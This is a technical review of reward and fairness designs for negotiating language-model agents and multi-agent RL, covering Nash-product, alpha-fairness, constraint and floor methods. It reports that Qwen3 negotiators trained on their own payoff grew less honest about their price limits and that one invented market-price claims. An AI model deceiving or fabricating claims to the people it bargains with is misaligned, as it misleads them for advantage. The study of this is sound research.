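Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters in six negotiation games, using a method called SocialRL. The model represents a user, and its reward depends only on how good the outcome is for that user. In three of the games, the reward also adjusts for how difficult the situation is. If $z$ is the agent's result as a fraction of the highest possible score and $m$ is a reference result, the reward is

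$$r = \frac{\sigma\!\left(\frac{z-m}{0.2}\right)-\sigma\!\left(\frac{-m}{0.2}\right)}{\sigma\!\left(\frac{1-m}{0.2}\right)-\sigma\!\left(\frac{-m}{0.2}\right)}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

When the agents divide items, the reference is the best result the agent could get from a deal that is both Pareto efficient and envy-free. Fairness affects where the reward rises fastest, but the agent always earns more for a better result, whatever its partner gets. With $m = 0.6$, improving from 0.4 to 0.6 adds 0.28 to the reward, while improving from 0 to 0.2 adds only 0.09 (own arithmetic). An agent therefore loses little reward by refusing a very poor deal.

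In CaSiNo, where two campers divide food, water and firewood, the untrained model conceded too much in 17.3% of games. Training on its own result lowered this to 13.6% and raised the share of games in which it strongly protected its own interests from 17.3% to 24.2%. A version that had only imitated example negotiations over-conceded in 29.4% of games, which suggests that it had learned to be agreeable without learning what to keep for itself. The average score improved only slightly, from 0.476 to 0.503.

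The effect was much larger in Marketplace, where the agent buys a product from a seller. The untrained buyer opened at 96% of the highest price it was willing to pay, and it revealed that price or its budget in 62% of its opening messages. After training, it opened at 36% and almost never revealed either. Its average share of the bargaining range rose from 0.17 to 0.84. Since the two sides' shares of a completed deal add up to 1, most of this gain came from the seller.

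Training did not simply make the model refuse more. In Hua and colleagues' version of Deal or No Deal, the fully trained agent failed to reach a deal in 0.5% of games, compared with 4.5% for a version trained only by imitation. In a game about scheduling meetings, though, it arranged fewer of them, 74% instead of 92%, while the share at the best available time for its user rose from 16% to 38%. (The comparison model for scheduling had already trained on Marketplace, so these differences do not measure progress from an untrained model.)

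In a price negotiation based on Craigslist listings, imitation raised the share of messages that mentioned market prices or comparable products from 3.7% to 29.6%. The game gives the agent no such information, and the agent invented some of these claims. Hua and colleagues count this as a limitation.

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, measured honesty directly. In their game, a buyer and a seller each name a price and send a message in every round. If the buyer offers at least as much as the seller asks, they trade at the midpoint. There is always a price that would benefit both. The researchers trained a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, using its own share of the surplus as the reward, or zero if there was no deal. They used two related algorithms, GRPO and CISPO. GPT-5.2 then rated how honest each agent's claims about its own price limit were, on a scale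 from 0 to 4.

The table shows how training one agent changed its results against an untrained partner. The trained agent had access to both sides' limits, while its partner had access only to its own.

| Trained side and algorithm | Price shift in its favour, as a fraction of the surplus | Change in its honesty score |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | 0.45 | −0.35 |
| Buyer, CISPO | 0.46 | −0.36 |
| Seller, GRPO | 0.35 | −0.44 |
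| Seller, CISPO | 0.47 | −0.72 |

Every trained agent bargained harder and became less honest. The seller trained with CISPO pushed the average price above the buyer's limit. The untrained buyer went from keeping about 63% of the surplus on average to making a small loss, although it could have walked away. The seller's aggression also lowered the deal rate, by 13 percentage points with GRPO and by 28 with CISPO.

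Part of the fall in honesty depends on the training method. For the main results, Miceli-Barone and colleagues ranked 16 negotiations of the same scenario from worst to best and trained on the ranks. When they trained on the actual rewards instead, the CISPO buyer's honesty fell by 0.18 rather than 0.36, and the GRPO buyer's fell by 0.30 rather than 0.35. Untrained sellers that faced the CISPO buyer also became slightly less honest, so the GRPO results are clearer evidence that training an agent on its own payoff encourages deception.

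The researchers also trained a single model to play both roles against itself. Prices moved in the seller's favour in most conditions, even though an even split might be expected from a model that gains as a buyer what it loses as a seller. The two copies also closed fewer deals than before training. In one condition, the share of the available surplus they captured fell from 0.900 to 0.831.

According to the paper's main text, joint training reduced total welfare by up to 0.14 of the surplus, but the appendix attributes that figure to the trained model playing a seller against an untrained buyer. When both sides used the trained model, the largest loss was 0.08.

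Such a loss is possible because each training negotiation rewards the model for the result of one role. Asking for more therefore benefits the agent as long as its gain from the deals that still close exceeds its loss from those that fail. The reward does not include the partner's loss from a failed deal (own reasoning). An efficiency term would include it, and a fairness term would reduce the gain from asking for more. The selfish pairs that deadlocked in Deal or No Deal had a similar problem, though their models were much simpler.

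Neither study separately penalized agents for breaking their own limits. Such a penalty would stop an agent from accepting a loss but not from misleading its partner.

### Generosity that depends on the partner

A fixed stake, like a fixed social value orientation, gives an agent the same attitude to everyone. An agent can instead become less generous when its partner exploits it. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) studies a rule of this kind that uses only efficiency and fairness. The agent has no separate term for its own payoff, but it changes the weight on fairness according to how unequal the payoffs are.

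Two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect, using strategies that depend only on the previous round. At each learning step, a player considers a small change to its strategy. A selfish learner adopts the change if it raises the player's own payoff. A learner using the new rule, called fairness-mediated team learning, judges the change by efficiency (whether it raises the sum of the two payoffs) with probability $\omega$, and otherwise by fairness (whether it shrinks the gap between them). The probability $\omega$ falls as the current gap grows, so the learner concentrates on efficiency when payoffs are nearly equal and shifts towards fairness as they become less equal.

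In the donation game, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. If X always cooperates and Y always defects, X gets −1 and Y gets 2, for a total of 1 and a gap of 3. If both defect, each gets zero. Under a fixed reward of the total minus $\lambda$ times the gap, being exploited scores $1 - 3\lambda$ and mutual defection scores 0. With $\lambda$ below 1/3, X prefers to be exploited. With $\lambda$ above 1/3, X escapes exploitation but then has no reason to be the first to cooperate again. The changing weight avoids this choice, because the large gap directs X away from being exploited and the equal payoffs under mutual defection direct it back towards raising the total. (This is own arithmetic and compares only players that always cooperate or always defect.)

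The learner starts to cooperate occasionally and eventually finds a strategy that cooperates more when the other player does. Once cooperation is the best reply to that strategy, a selfish opponent learns to cooperate too. In simulations with these payoffs, two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation only about 6% of the time. When one learner used the new rule and the other was still selfish, most pairs ended up cooperating.

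The rule can also lead players to take turns. McAvoy and colleagues tested a game in which two players get 1 each if both cooperate, but if only one cooperates, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.5. If they take turns cooperating, each averages 1.25. Two selfish learners ended up with 1 each in more than 99% of runs, but when one learner was fairness-mediated, both averaged 1.25 in more than 99% of runs.

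The rule fails when an outcome is fair but poor and neither player can improve the total alone. Suppose two players get 4 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, while a lone cooperator gets 0 and its partner gets 3. From mutual defection, cooperating alone lowers the total from 4 to 3 and makes the payoffs unequal, so it is worse on both objectives (own arithmetic). In games with this ranking of payoffs, McAvoy and colleagues found that even two fairness-mediated learners sometimes stayed at a poor outcome, although less often than selfish learners.

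They also let the learning rules compete, with more successful rules spreading through a population. Selfish learning lost ground in most of the classic games they tried, provided players changed their learning rules much more slowly than their strategies. When both changed at a similar pace, selfish learning won. This is a concern for a designer whose users can easily replace a cooperative agent with a selfish one, because the cooperative agent's advantage depends on its partner having time to adapt (own reasoning).

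These results come from strategies with few parameters, where the learner can calculate exactly how a proposed change would affect both players. Agents in larger environments have to estimate this from experience. Advantage Alignment, one method for training such agents to reciprocate, encourages actions that benefit the partner when the interaction has gone well for the agent so far and discourages them when it has gone badly. In experiments from 2025, an opponent trained against a fixed model learned to exploit it, while an opponent trained against a reciprocating model learned to cooperate.

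The reciprocating agent's network does not need to change during this test. The agent only has to make exploitation unprofitable by responding to what its partner did earlier. In the ten-unit game, B could accept five units quickly but hold out longer against a partner that had previously demanded nine. To do this, B must recognise its partner and remember earlier games. If B meets each partner only once, it can respond only to offers in the current negotiation and has to rely more on a fixed stake (own reasoning).

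## Constraints and welfare functions in place of a weighted sum

An own-payoff term gives the designer one more weight to tune, but some outcomes are out of reach at any setting of the weights. Suppose an agent can learn three policies, which score (1, 0), (0.5, 0.4) and (0, 1) on efficiency and fairness, and the designer wants the compromise in the middle. With a weight of $\beta$ on fairness, the weighted sums are $1-\beta$, $0.5-0.1\beta$ and $\beta$. One of the outer two always scores at least 0.5. The middle policy scores that much only at $\beta = 0$, where the first policy scores 1, so no $\beta$ selects it. (All the calculations from here to the threshold-reward study are own arithmetic.)

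A designer who swept $\beta$ would see the behaviour jump from one extreme to the other at 0.5, and might wrongly conclude that no compromise existed. Maximising efficiency subject to a fairness of at least 0.4 selects the middle policy, because the constraint rules out the first policy and the third is less efficient.

This assumes the agent must always follow the same policy. If it can follow the first policy in 60% of episodes and the third in 40%, it averages (0.6, 0.4), which is more efficient than the middle policy and just as fair on average. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020) likewise point out in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* that a randomised policy can be fairer than any deterministic one. But under this mixture, 60% of episodes have a fairness of zero. A designer who objects to that has to apply the constraint to each episode rather than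 to the average.

### Training with a Lagrange multiplier

Most learning algorithms maximise a single number, so the designer has to turn the constraint into part of the reward. The usual way is to let training adjust the weight. If $E$ is efficiency, $F$ is fairness and $c$ is the lowest acceptable fairness, the agent trains on

$$E + \lambda(F - c),$$

where $\lambda$ is called a Lagrange multiplier. After each round of training, the program measures $F$ and updates the multiplier:

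$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda - \eta(F-c)\bigr).$$

The step size $\eta$ is a small positive number. $\lambda$ rises when fairness is below $c$, which gives fairness more weight, and falls when fairness is above $c$. When this works, $\lambda$ settles at a weight just large enough to meet the constraint, and the designer only has to choose the minimum level of fairness $c$.

At each moment, though, the agent is still maximising a weighted sum. With $c = 0.4$, the three policies score $1-0.4\lambda$, 0.5 and $0.6\lambda$. The first is best when $\lambda$ is below 1 and the third is best when it is above 1. The second is never best, because the better of the other two always scores at least 0.6. Under the first policy $\lambda$ rises by $0.4\eta$ per update, and under the third it falls by $0.6\eta$, so training swings between the two indefinitely. Over time it spends 60% of its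 updates on the first policy and 40% on the third, which is the mixture from before. But the designer normally keeps the final network, which will be one of the two extremes. Real agents also take time to respond to a new $\lambda$, which lets $\lambda$ overshoot.

If no policy can meet the constraint, for example because the designer requires a fairness of 0.9 when the highest achievable is 0.8, $\lambda$ rises without limit. The efficiency term eventually becomes negligible and the agent maximises fairness alone, even if that means keeping everyone equally poor. A plot of $\lambda$ helps to distinguish an infeasible constraint from oscillating training, because $\lambda$ climbs steadily in the first case and goes up and down in the second.

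A fixed penalty on the shortfall avoids the oscillation in this example. If the agent trains on $E - \kappa\max(0,\ 0.4 - F)$ in each episode, the three policies score $1-0.4\kappa$, 0.5 and 0, so the middle policy is best for any $\kappa$ above 1.25. Unlike the weighted sum, this objective does not reward fairness beyond 0.4, so the third policy scores 0 despite being perfectly fair.

### A floor under each agent's payoff

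A constraint on equality can still lead to levelling down. If (9,1) and (1,1) are the only possible outcomes and the designer caps the payoff gap at two, the constrained optimum is (1,1). A floor under each agent's payoff avoids this, because destroying one agent's payoff never lifts another above its floor. In the ten-unit game, maximising the total with a floor of three units each excludes both (9,1) and (1,1) and allows every whole-unit split from (3,7) to (7,3), but it does not determine which of these splits to choose.

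To train with these floors, the designer gives each agent's payoff its own multiplier:

$$x_A + x_B + \mu_A(x_A - 3) + \mu_B(x_B - 3).$$

The multiplier $\mu_B$ works like an own-payoff weight for B that grows only while B gets less than three units. A policy of always conceding would therefore not stay optimal for long. However, dividing ten units is another case where a weighted sum favours extremes. Whenever $\mu_B$ is larger than $\mu_A$, the reward is highest if B gets all ten units. A is then below its floor, so $\mu_A$ grows until it exceeds $\mu_B$, and the best split becomes all ten units for A.

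Floors can be infeasible too. With a floor of six units each, the two shortfalls add up to two units in every possible deal, so the sum of the multipliers never stops growing. A floor equal to an agent's reservation value is always feasible because the agent can meet it by walking away.

### A reward that penalises poor deals

*The Art of Saying No*, an anonymous 2026 submission to the language-processing conference EMNLP, puts a floor into the reward of a negotiating language model. Let $\rho$ be the value of the agent's share of the items, as a fraction of the most it could have got. Then

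$$R = \begin{cases}\rho & \text{for a deal with } \rho \ge 0.4,\\ -0.5 & \text{for a deal with } \rho < 0.4,\\ 0 & \text{for no deal.}\end{cases}$$

The penalty for breaking the required format is 1 point. The comparison reward, called the surplus reward, is $\rho$ for any deal. A deal at 0.3 scores higher than walking away under the surplus reward but lower under the threshold reward. Neither reward has a fairness term, and the floor protects only the learner.

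The experimenters trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model once under each reward, using GRPO and a frozen copy of the model as the partner. Training drew equally on four datasets. In AmazonHistoryPrice and CraigslistBargains, the learner is a buyer haggling over a price. In CaSiNo and Deal or No Deal, the learner and its partner divide items. The threshold applied only to dividing items, because in price bargaining it would have penalized acceptable deals with thin margins.

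The table shows results from 100 test scenarios per dataset, against the training partner and GPT-5.4. The fifth column is this report's own calculation, with failed talks counted as zero.

| Game and partner | Reward | Deals closed | Average $\rho$ in those deals | Average per negotiation | Pareto efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal, Qwen3 | Threshold | 78% | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
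| | Surplus | 90% | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| CaSiNo, Qwen3 | Threshold | 76% | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| | Surplus | 78% | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Deal or No Deal, GPT-5.4 | Threshold | 87% | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| | Surplus | 98% | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| CaSiNo, GPT-5.4 | Threshold | 77% | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| | Surplus | 96% | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.56 |

In Deal or No Deal, the threshold agent closed fewer deals but got more from each, improving from 0.55 to 0.70. The improvement is only about 0.05 when failed talks are included. The agent's deals were also more often Pareto efficient, although the reward had no term for this. According to the paper, very lopsided splits tend to be inefficient, so an agent that refuses them also improves the joint result.

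In CaSiNo, the average deal against the training partner stayed at 0.58. The two rewards are identical above 0.4, so the threshold has little effect if most deals already exceed it (own reasoning). Against GPT-5.4, the threshold agent got better deals than the surplus agent but earned less per negotiation because almost a quarter of its negotiations ended without a deal.

The largest difference between the two agents is harder to attribute to the threshold. On AmazonHistoryPrice, the buyer's average share of the surplus was 0.80 after threshold training and 0.47 after surplus training, but both runs used the same reward for that dataset. The paper suggests that a willingness to walk away carried over from dividing items to haggling. That may be right, but with one training run per reward, the difference could also be due to chance. The advantage disappeared against a stronger partner, GPT-5.4,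 where the two buyers averaged 0.01 and −0.02.

The threshold is also higher than a reservation value in the usual sense, because failing to reach a deal in these games is worth zero. An agent that refuses a deal at 0.3 is therefore giving up something better than its alternative, which helps only if the partner then improves its offer. Against GPT-5.4, the agent walked away in at most 4% of negotiations and otherwise tended to get stuck proposing the same terms repeatedly. A higher threshold would make this worse. Two agents with identical values for the items cannot both get more than half, so if both trained with a threshold above 0.5, they could never reach a deal that satisfied both (own reasoning).

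### Multiplying payoffs instead of adding them

A welfare function needs neither a floor nor a separate fairness weight. The Nash product, which multiplies the agents' payoffs, gives 25 for (5,5), 9 for (9,1), 1 for (1,1) and 0 for (10,0), so it penalises both concession and levelling down. If both payoffs are positive, destroying a unit lowers the product, while moving a unit from the richer agent to the poorer one raises it if their payoffs differ by more than one unit.

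The table compares it with other welfare functions. (All the calculations in this subsection are own arithmetic.)

| Welfare function | (5,5) | (9,1) | (1,1) | (10,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Alpha-fairness, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 8.9 | 8 | 4 | 6.3 |
| Nash product | 25 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Alpha-fairness, $\alpha = 2$ | −0.4 | −1.1 | −2 | −∞ |
| Generalised Gini, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | 5 | 3.4 | 1 | 3 |
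| Max-min (lowest payoff) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

However, a Nash product does not make an agent favor its own payoff over the other agent's, because swapping the two payoffs leaves the product unchanged. Suppose B trains on this product in the ten-unit game, payoffs shrink by 10% per round, and A will accept an even split in the next round. Refusing an offer then yields a product of $4.5 \times 4.5 = 20.25$. B therefore refuses two units ($2 \times 8 = 16$) and accepts three ($3 \times 7 = 21$), but it also refuses eight, because the product is the same as for two.

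A selfish partner, A, can still exploit this agent, B. If there is no deadline and both discount at the same rate, A can limit B to about 2.1 units, whereas an agent trained on its own payoff would get 4.7. B concedes more because it counts A's losses as well as its own, and a round of delay shrinks both payoffs, which cuts their product by 19%. B still gets more than an agent with no stake, which accepts zero from the same partner when its fairness weight is too low.

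When agents have outside options, the designer should multiply their gains over their reservation values. Two losses also multiply to a positive number, so the reward must rule out losses separately. In the earlier trade at \$90, the seller and the buyer each lost \$10, so the product is +100, whereas walking away scores zero. Scoring a bad deal above no deal is worse than the tie between them that misled the 8B seller.

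The designer also has to choose between multiplying average payoffs and averaging the products. If a coin toss decides whether the outcome is (10,0) or (0,10), the average payoffs are (5,5) and their product is 25, but the product in each game is zero, so the average product is zero too. If the designer multiplies average payoffs, the coin toss counts as perfectly fair, which may be acceptable for agents that meet thousands of times but not for people who negotiate once.

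### What justifies the product

Mandal and Gan set out four conditions for a measure of welfare and prove that only the Nash product, or a measure that ranks policies in the same order, meets all of them. Three of the conditions are Pareto optimality, equal treatment of all agents, and continuity, which requires that for any policy ranked between two others, some blend of those two ranks equal to it. The fourth is that a comparison between two policies may depend only on the ratio by which each agent's payoff changes. The generalised Gini function and max-min both fail the fourth condition, and max-min also fails Pareto optimality.

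The fourth condition makes the unit of each agent's payoff irrelevant, which is useful when nobody knows how to compare the payoffs. If an apple is worth two points to A and one to B, splitting the apples equally maximises the Nash product, while equalising the payoffs maximises a generalised Gini function with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 (own arithmetic). Someone who thinks the payoffs are comparable may prefer to equalise them, and would then reject the fourth condition.

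Mandal and Gan also show that the policy with the highest Nash product guarantees each of $n$ agents at least $1/n$ of what it would get under the max-min policy. But for the Nash product, their lower bound on regret, the total amount by which a learner falls short of the best policy during training, grows exponentially with the number of agents. Part of this growth comes from scale, since a product of $n$ payoffs that can each reach $H$ can reach $H^n$ (own reasoning). Their upper bounds for max-min and the generalised Gini function do not grow with the number of agents.

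### From the total to the worst-off agent

Alpha-fairness lets the designer choose how strongly to favour poorer agents. It adds up

$$U_\alpha(x) = \frac{x^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}$$

over all agents, or $\ln x$ when $\alpha = 1$. At $\alpha = 0$ this is the total payoff. At $\alpha = 1$ it ranks outcomes exactly as the Nash product does, because the sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the product. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, only the worst-off agent matters.

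That limit is max-min, which can leave gains unused because it ranks (9,1) no higher than (1,1). Siddique and colleagues describe a simple correction within the generalised Gini family that gives nearly all the weight to the lowest payoff and a very small positive weight to the others. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, (9,1) scores 1.08 and (1,1) scores 1 (own arithmetic). As long as every weight is positive and lower payoffs get larger weights, the score rises with any gain that hurts nobody and with any transfer from a richer agent to a poorer one that doesn't reverse their order.

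These functions complicate learning because the right action can depend on past payoffs. Suppose A has received nothing so far and B five units, and the next round offers (5,1) or (2,3). With a weight of 0.7 on the lower payoff and 0.3 on the higher, the second option is better on that round alone, at 2.3 against 2.2. Once earlier payoffs are counted, the first is better, at 5.3 against 3.8 (own arithmetic). Siddique and colleagues explain that a policy that is optimal from the start may therefore look wrong from a later state, and that methods that work backwards from one state to the next no longer apply directly. They prove that, under a mild condition on how the states connect, the choice of policy does not depend on the starting state if the agents maximise their long-run average payoffs.

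### Logarithms near zero

In February 2026, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, built the logarithmic version into multi-agent learning. If $V_i$ is agent $i$'s expected return, the agent maximises

$$\log V_i + \theta\sum_{j\ne i}\log V_j.$$

The weight $\theta$ sets how much the agent cares about the others. At $\theta = 1$, every agent maximises the Nash product.

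In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 2 each for mutual defection, and 4 for a lone defector and 1 for its partner, cooperation becomes stable under their formula once $\theta$ reaches 0.26. If the agents added payoffs instead of their logarithms, with the same weights, $\theta$ would have to reach 0.5. Lowering the partner's payoff from 1 to 0.1 reduces the 0.26 threshold to about 0.08, because the logarithm of a payoff falls without limit as the payoff approaches zero (own arithmetic).

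The same property also causes problems in training. The learning rule divides each agent's advantage by its expected return, so an agent with an expected return of 0.01 points gets a thousand times the weight of one with an expected return of 10. The logarithm is undefined at zero. Early in training, many agents earn almost nothing, and their returns are also the hardest to estimate (own reasoning).

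*α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026), published in June by the same four researchers, addresses this by adding a positive constant $\nu$ to every expected return before applying alpha-fairness. The size of the constant affects how strongly inequality is penalised. With $\nu = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the products for (5,5), (9,1), (1,1) and (10,0) become 36, 20, 4 and 11, so an outcome where one agent gets everything now ranks above one where both get 1. With $\nu = 10$, the products are 225, 209, 121 and 200, and inequality hardly lowers the product (own arithmetic). Both papers also assume that rewards are never negative, which would not hold in the versions of Cleanup and Harvest where agents fine one another.

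### What the two papers found in Cleanup

The February paper trained seven agents in Cleanup, in short episodes of 100 steps. Under the logarithmic objective, the agents together ate about 120 apples per episode, in roughly equal amounts. Agents trained on the group's total ate about 40, and two of the seven ate nearly all of them while the others cleaned or did nothing.

The total-payoff reward was not at fault, since it is higher for 120 apples than for 40 (own reasoning). The researchers describe a credit-assignment problem. Dividing by expected returns eases this problem by weakening the signal from the other agents' apples. The researchers also recommend testing the total-payoff agents with better algorithms.

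The June paper does this. In its methods, agents update their policies one at a time in random order. Each update takes account of the earlier ones, and none may change a policy too much. The researchers prove that in the idealised version the welfare objective never falls and the joint policies the process settles towards are Nash equilibria, though these may still be poor outcomes. The February paper has no such proof.

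With the stronger algorithms, the fair objective was barely more efficient in Cleanup, and the February method appeared to do better there than the new fair methods. In Harvest, the fair methods collected slightly more apples than the same algorithms trained on the total, with less inequality. The threefold gain in the first paper is therefore probably due more to the algorithm used for comparison than to the Nash product, although other settings may have differed too. The evidence for the reduction in inequality is stronger.

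A larger $\alpha$ generally made outcomes more equal, but training became unstable above 1. If one agent's expected return is ten points and another's is one, the poorer agent's weight is 10 times the richer one's at $\alpha = 1$, about 32 times at 1.5 and 100 times at 2 (my calculation, ignoring $\nu$). Xu and colleagues attribute the instability to the objective depending almost entirely on the agents that are learning worst, and say smaller updates only partly help.

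The February experiments also varied $\theta$. With the more stable of two algorithms, agents did best at $\theta = 0.7$. A value of 1.0 gave the lowest total and the most inequality, and 0.2 left agents too little incentive to clean. Giving extra weight to one's own payoff therefore seems to help even under a welfare function, as it did for agents that exchanged plain rewards.

Constraints such as a cap on the Gini index are easier to interpret, but Xu and colleagues chose a welfare function because existing constraint methods often suit only one kind of environment.

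### Hard and soft constraints on behaviour

A designer can also constrain how agents behave instead of what they receive. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, Grupen, Selman and Lee (2022) compared a hard and a soft constraint of this kind. Three pursuers chased one evader and shared a reward of 50 for catching it, minus 0.1 for every step without a capture. Without a fairness constraint, two pursuers learned to herd the evader towards the third, which made most of the captures. The researchers call a team fair if the distribution of captures does not depend on the agents' identities.

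The hard constraint, Fair-E, gives all pursuers the same network parameters. If two pursuers swap places, they also swap actions, so no pursuer can specialise in making the capture. The soft constraint, Fair-ER, lets each pursuer keep its own network but adds an adjustable penalty for choosing a different heading from its teammates.

The effect of each constraint on the capture rate depends on how hard the task is. The evader's speed was 1.0. Under Fair-E, the capture rate fell steeply once the pursuers were slower than 0.9, because slow pursuers need to divide the roles and the constraint forbids it. Fair-ER lowered the capture rate little or not at all down to a pursuer speed of 0.8. With weights between 0.1 and 0.5, the rate stayed high until about 0.7, but the outcomes were somewhat less fair. Grupen and colleagues show these effects as curves and do not give a single figure.

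A soft constraint can do worse than a hard one, as Fair-ER with a weight of 1.0 did compared with Fair-E. The fairness measure also has the familiar weakness of scoring failure as fair. At low speeds, even the unconstrained team scored as fair because its agents caught hardly anything and so, in the paper's words, "share equitably in failure".

La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, provide figures for the cost of a penalty on unequal payoffs. They modified PPO, a common learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. Their version, Fair-PPO, adds

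$$\lambda\Bigl(p\sum|R_x - R_y| + q\sum|V_x - V_y|\Bigr)$$

to the loss that training minimises. The sums compare agents with and without a disadvantage, $R$ is the reward an agent has collected, and $V$ is the reward it can still expect. The paper calls this a constraint, but its weights are fixed and do not respond to whether the agents meet any target. In effect it is a weighted sum.

The test was a berry-harvesting game in which half the agents could move only every other turn. Fair-PPO cut the disparity between slow and fast agents by up to 50–60%. But in the four policies with the smallest disparity, the fast agents earned 45–56% less than under ordinary PPO, and the slow agents 44–53% less.

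La Malfa and colleagues describe this as a shared sacrifice that does not fall mainly on the fast agents. It is also an especially wasteful form of levelling down, because the agents it was meant to help lost about half their reward. Suppose the fast agents had earned 100 and the slow ones 50. After losses of 56% and 53%, they would earn 44 and 23.5. The gap would have shrunk by 59%, but a slow agent would still earn only 53% as much as a fast one, up from 50% (own arithmetic). Most of the measured improvement could therefore come from everyone earning less.

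Another version of the penalty compared games in which every agent was slow with games in which none was. One policy trained with it raised the slow agents' rewards by 18% and the fast agents' by 5%, and scored 0.41 on the paper's measure of unfairness. The fairest policy trained with it scored 0.25, but the slow agents earned 42% less than under ordinary PPO. A designer who ranked the two policies by disparity would choose the second, which hurt the slow agents. A floor set at what the slow agents earned under ordinary PPO would have ruled out that policy.
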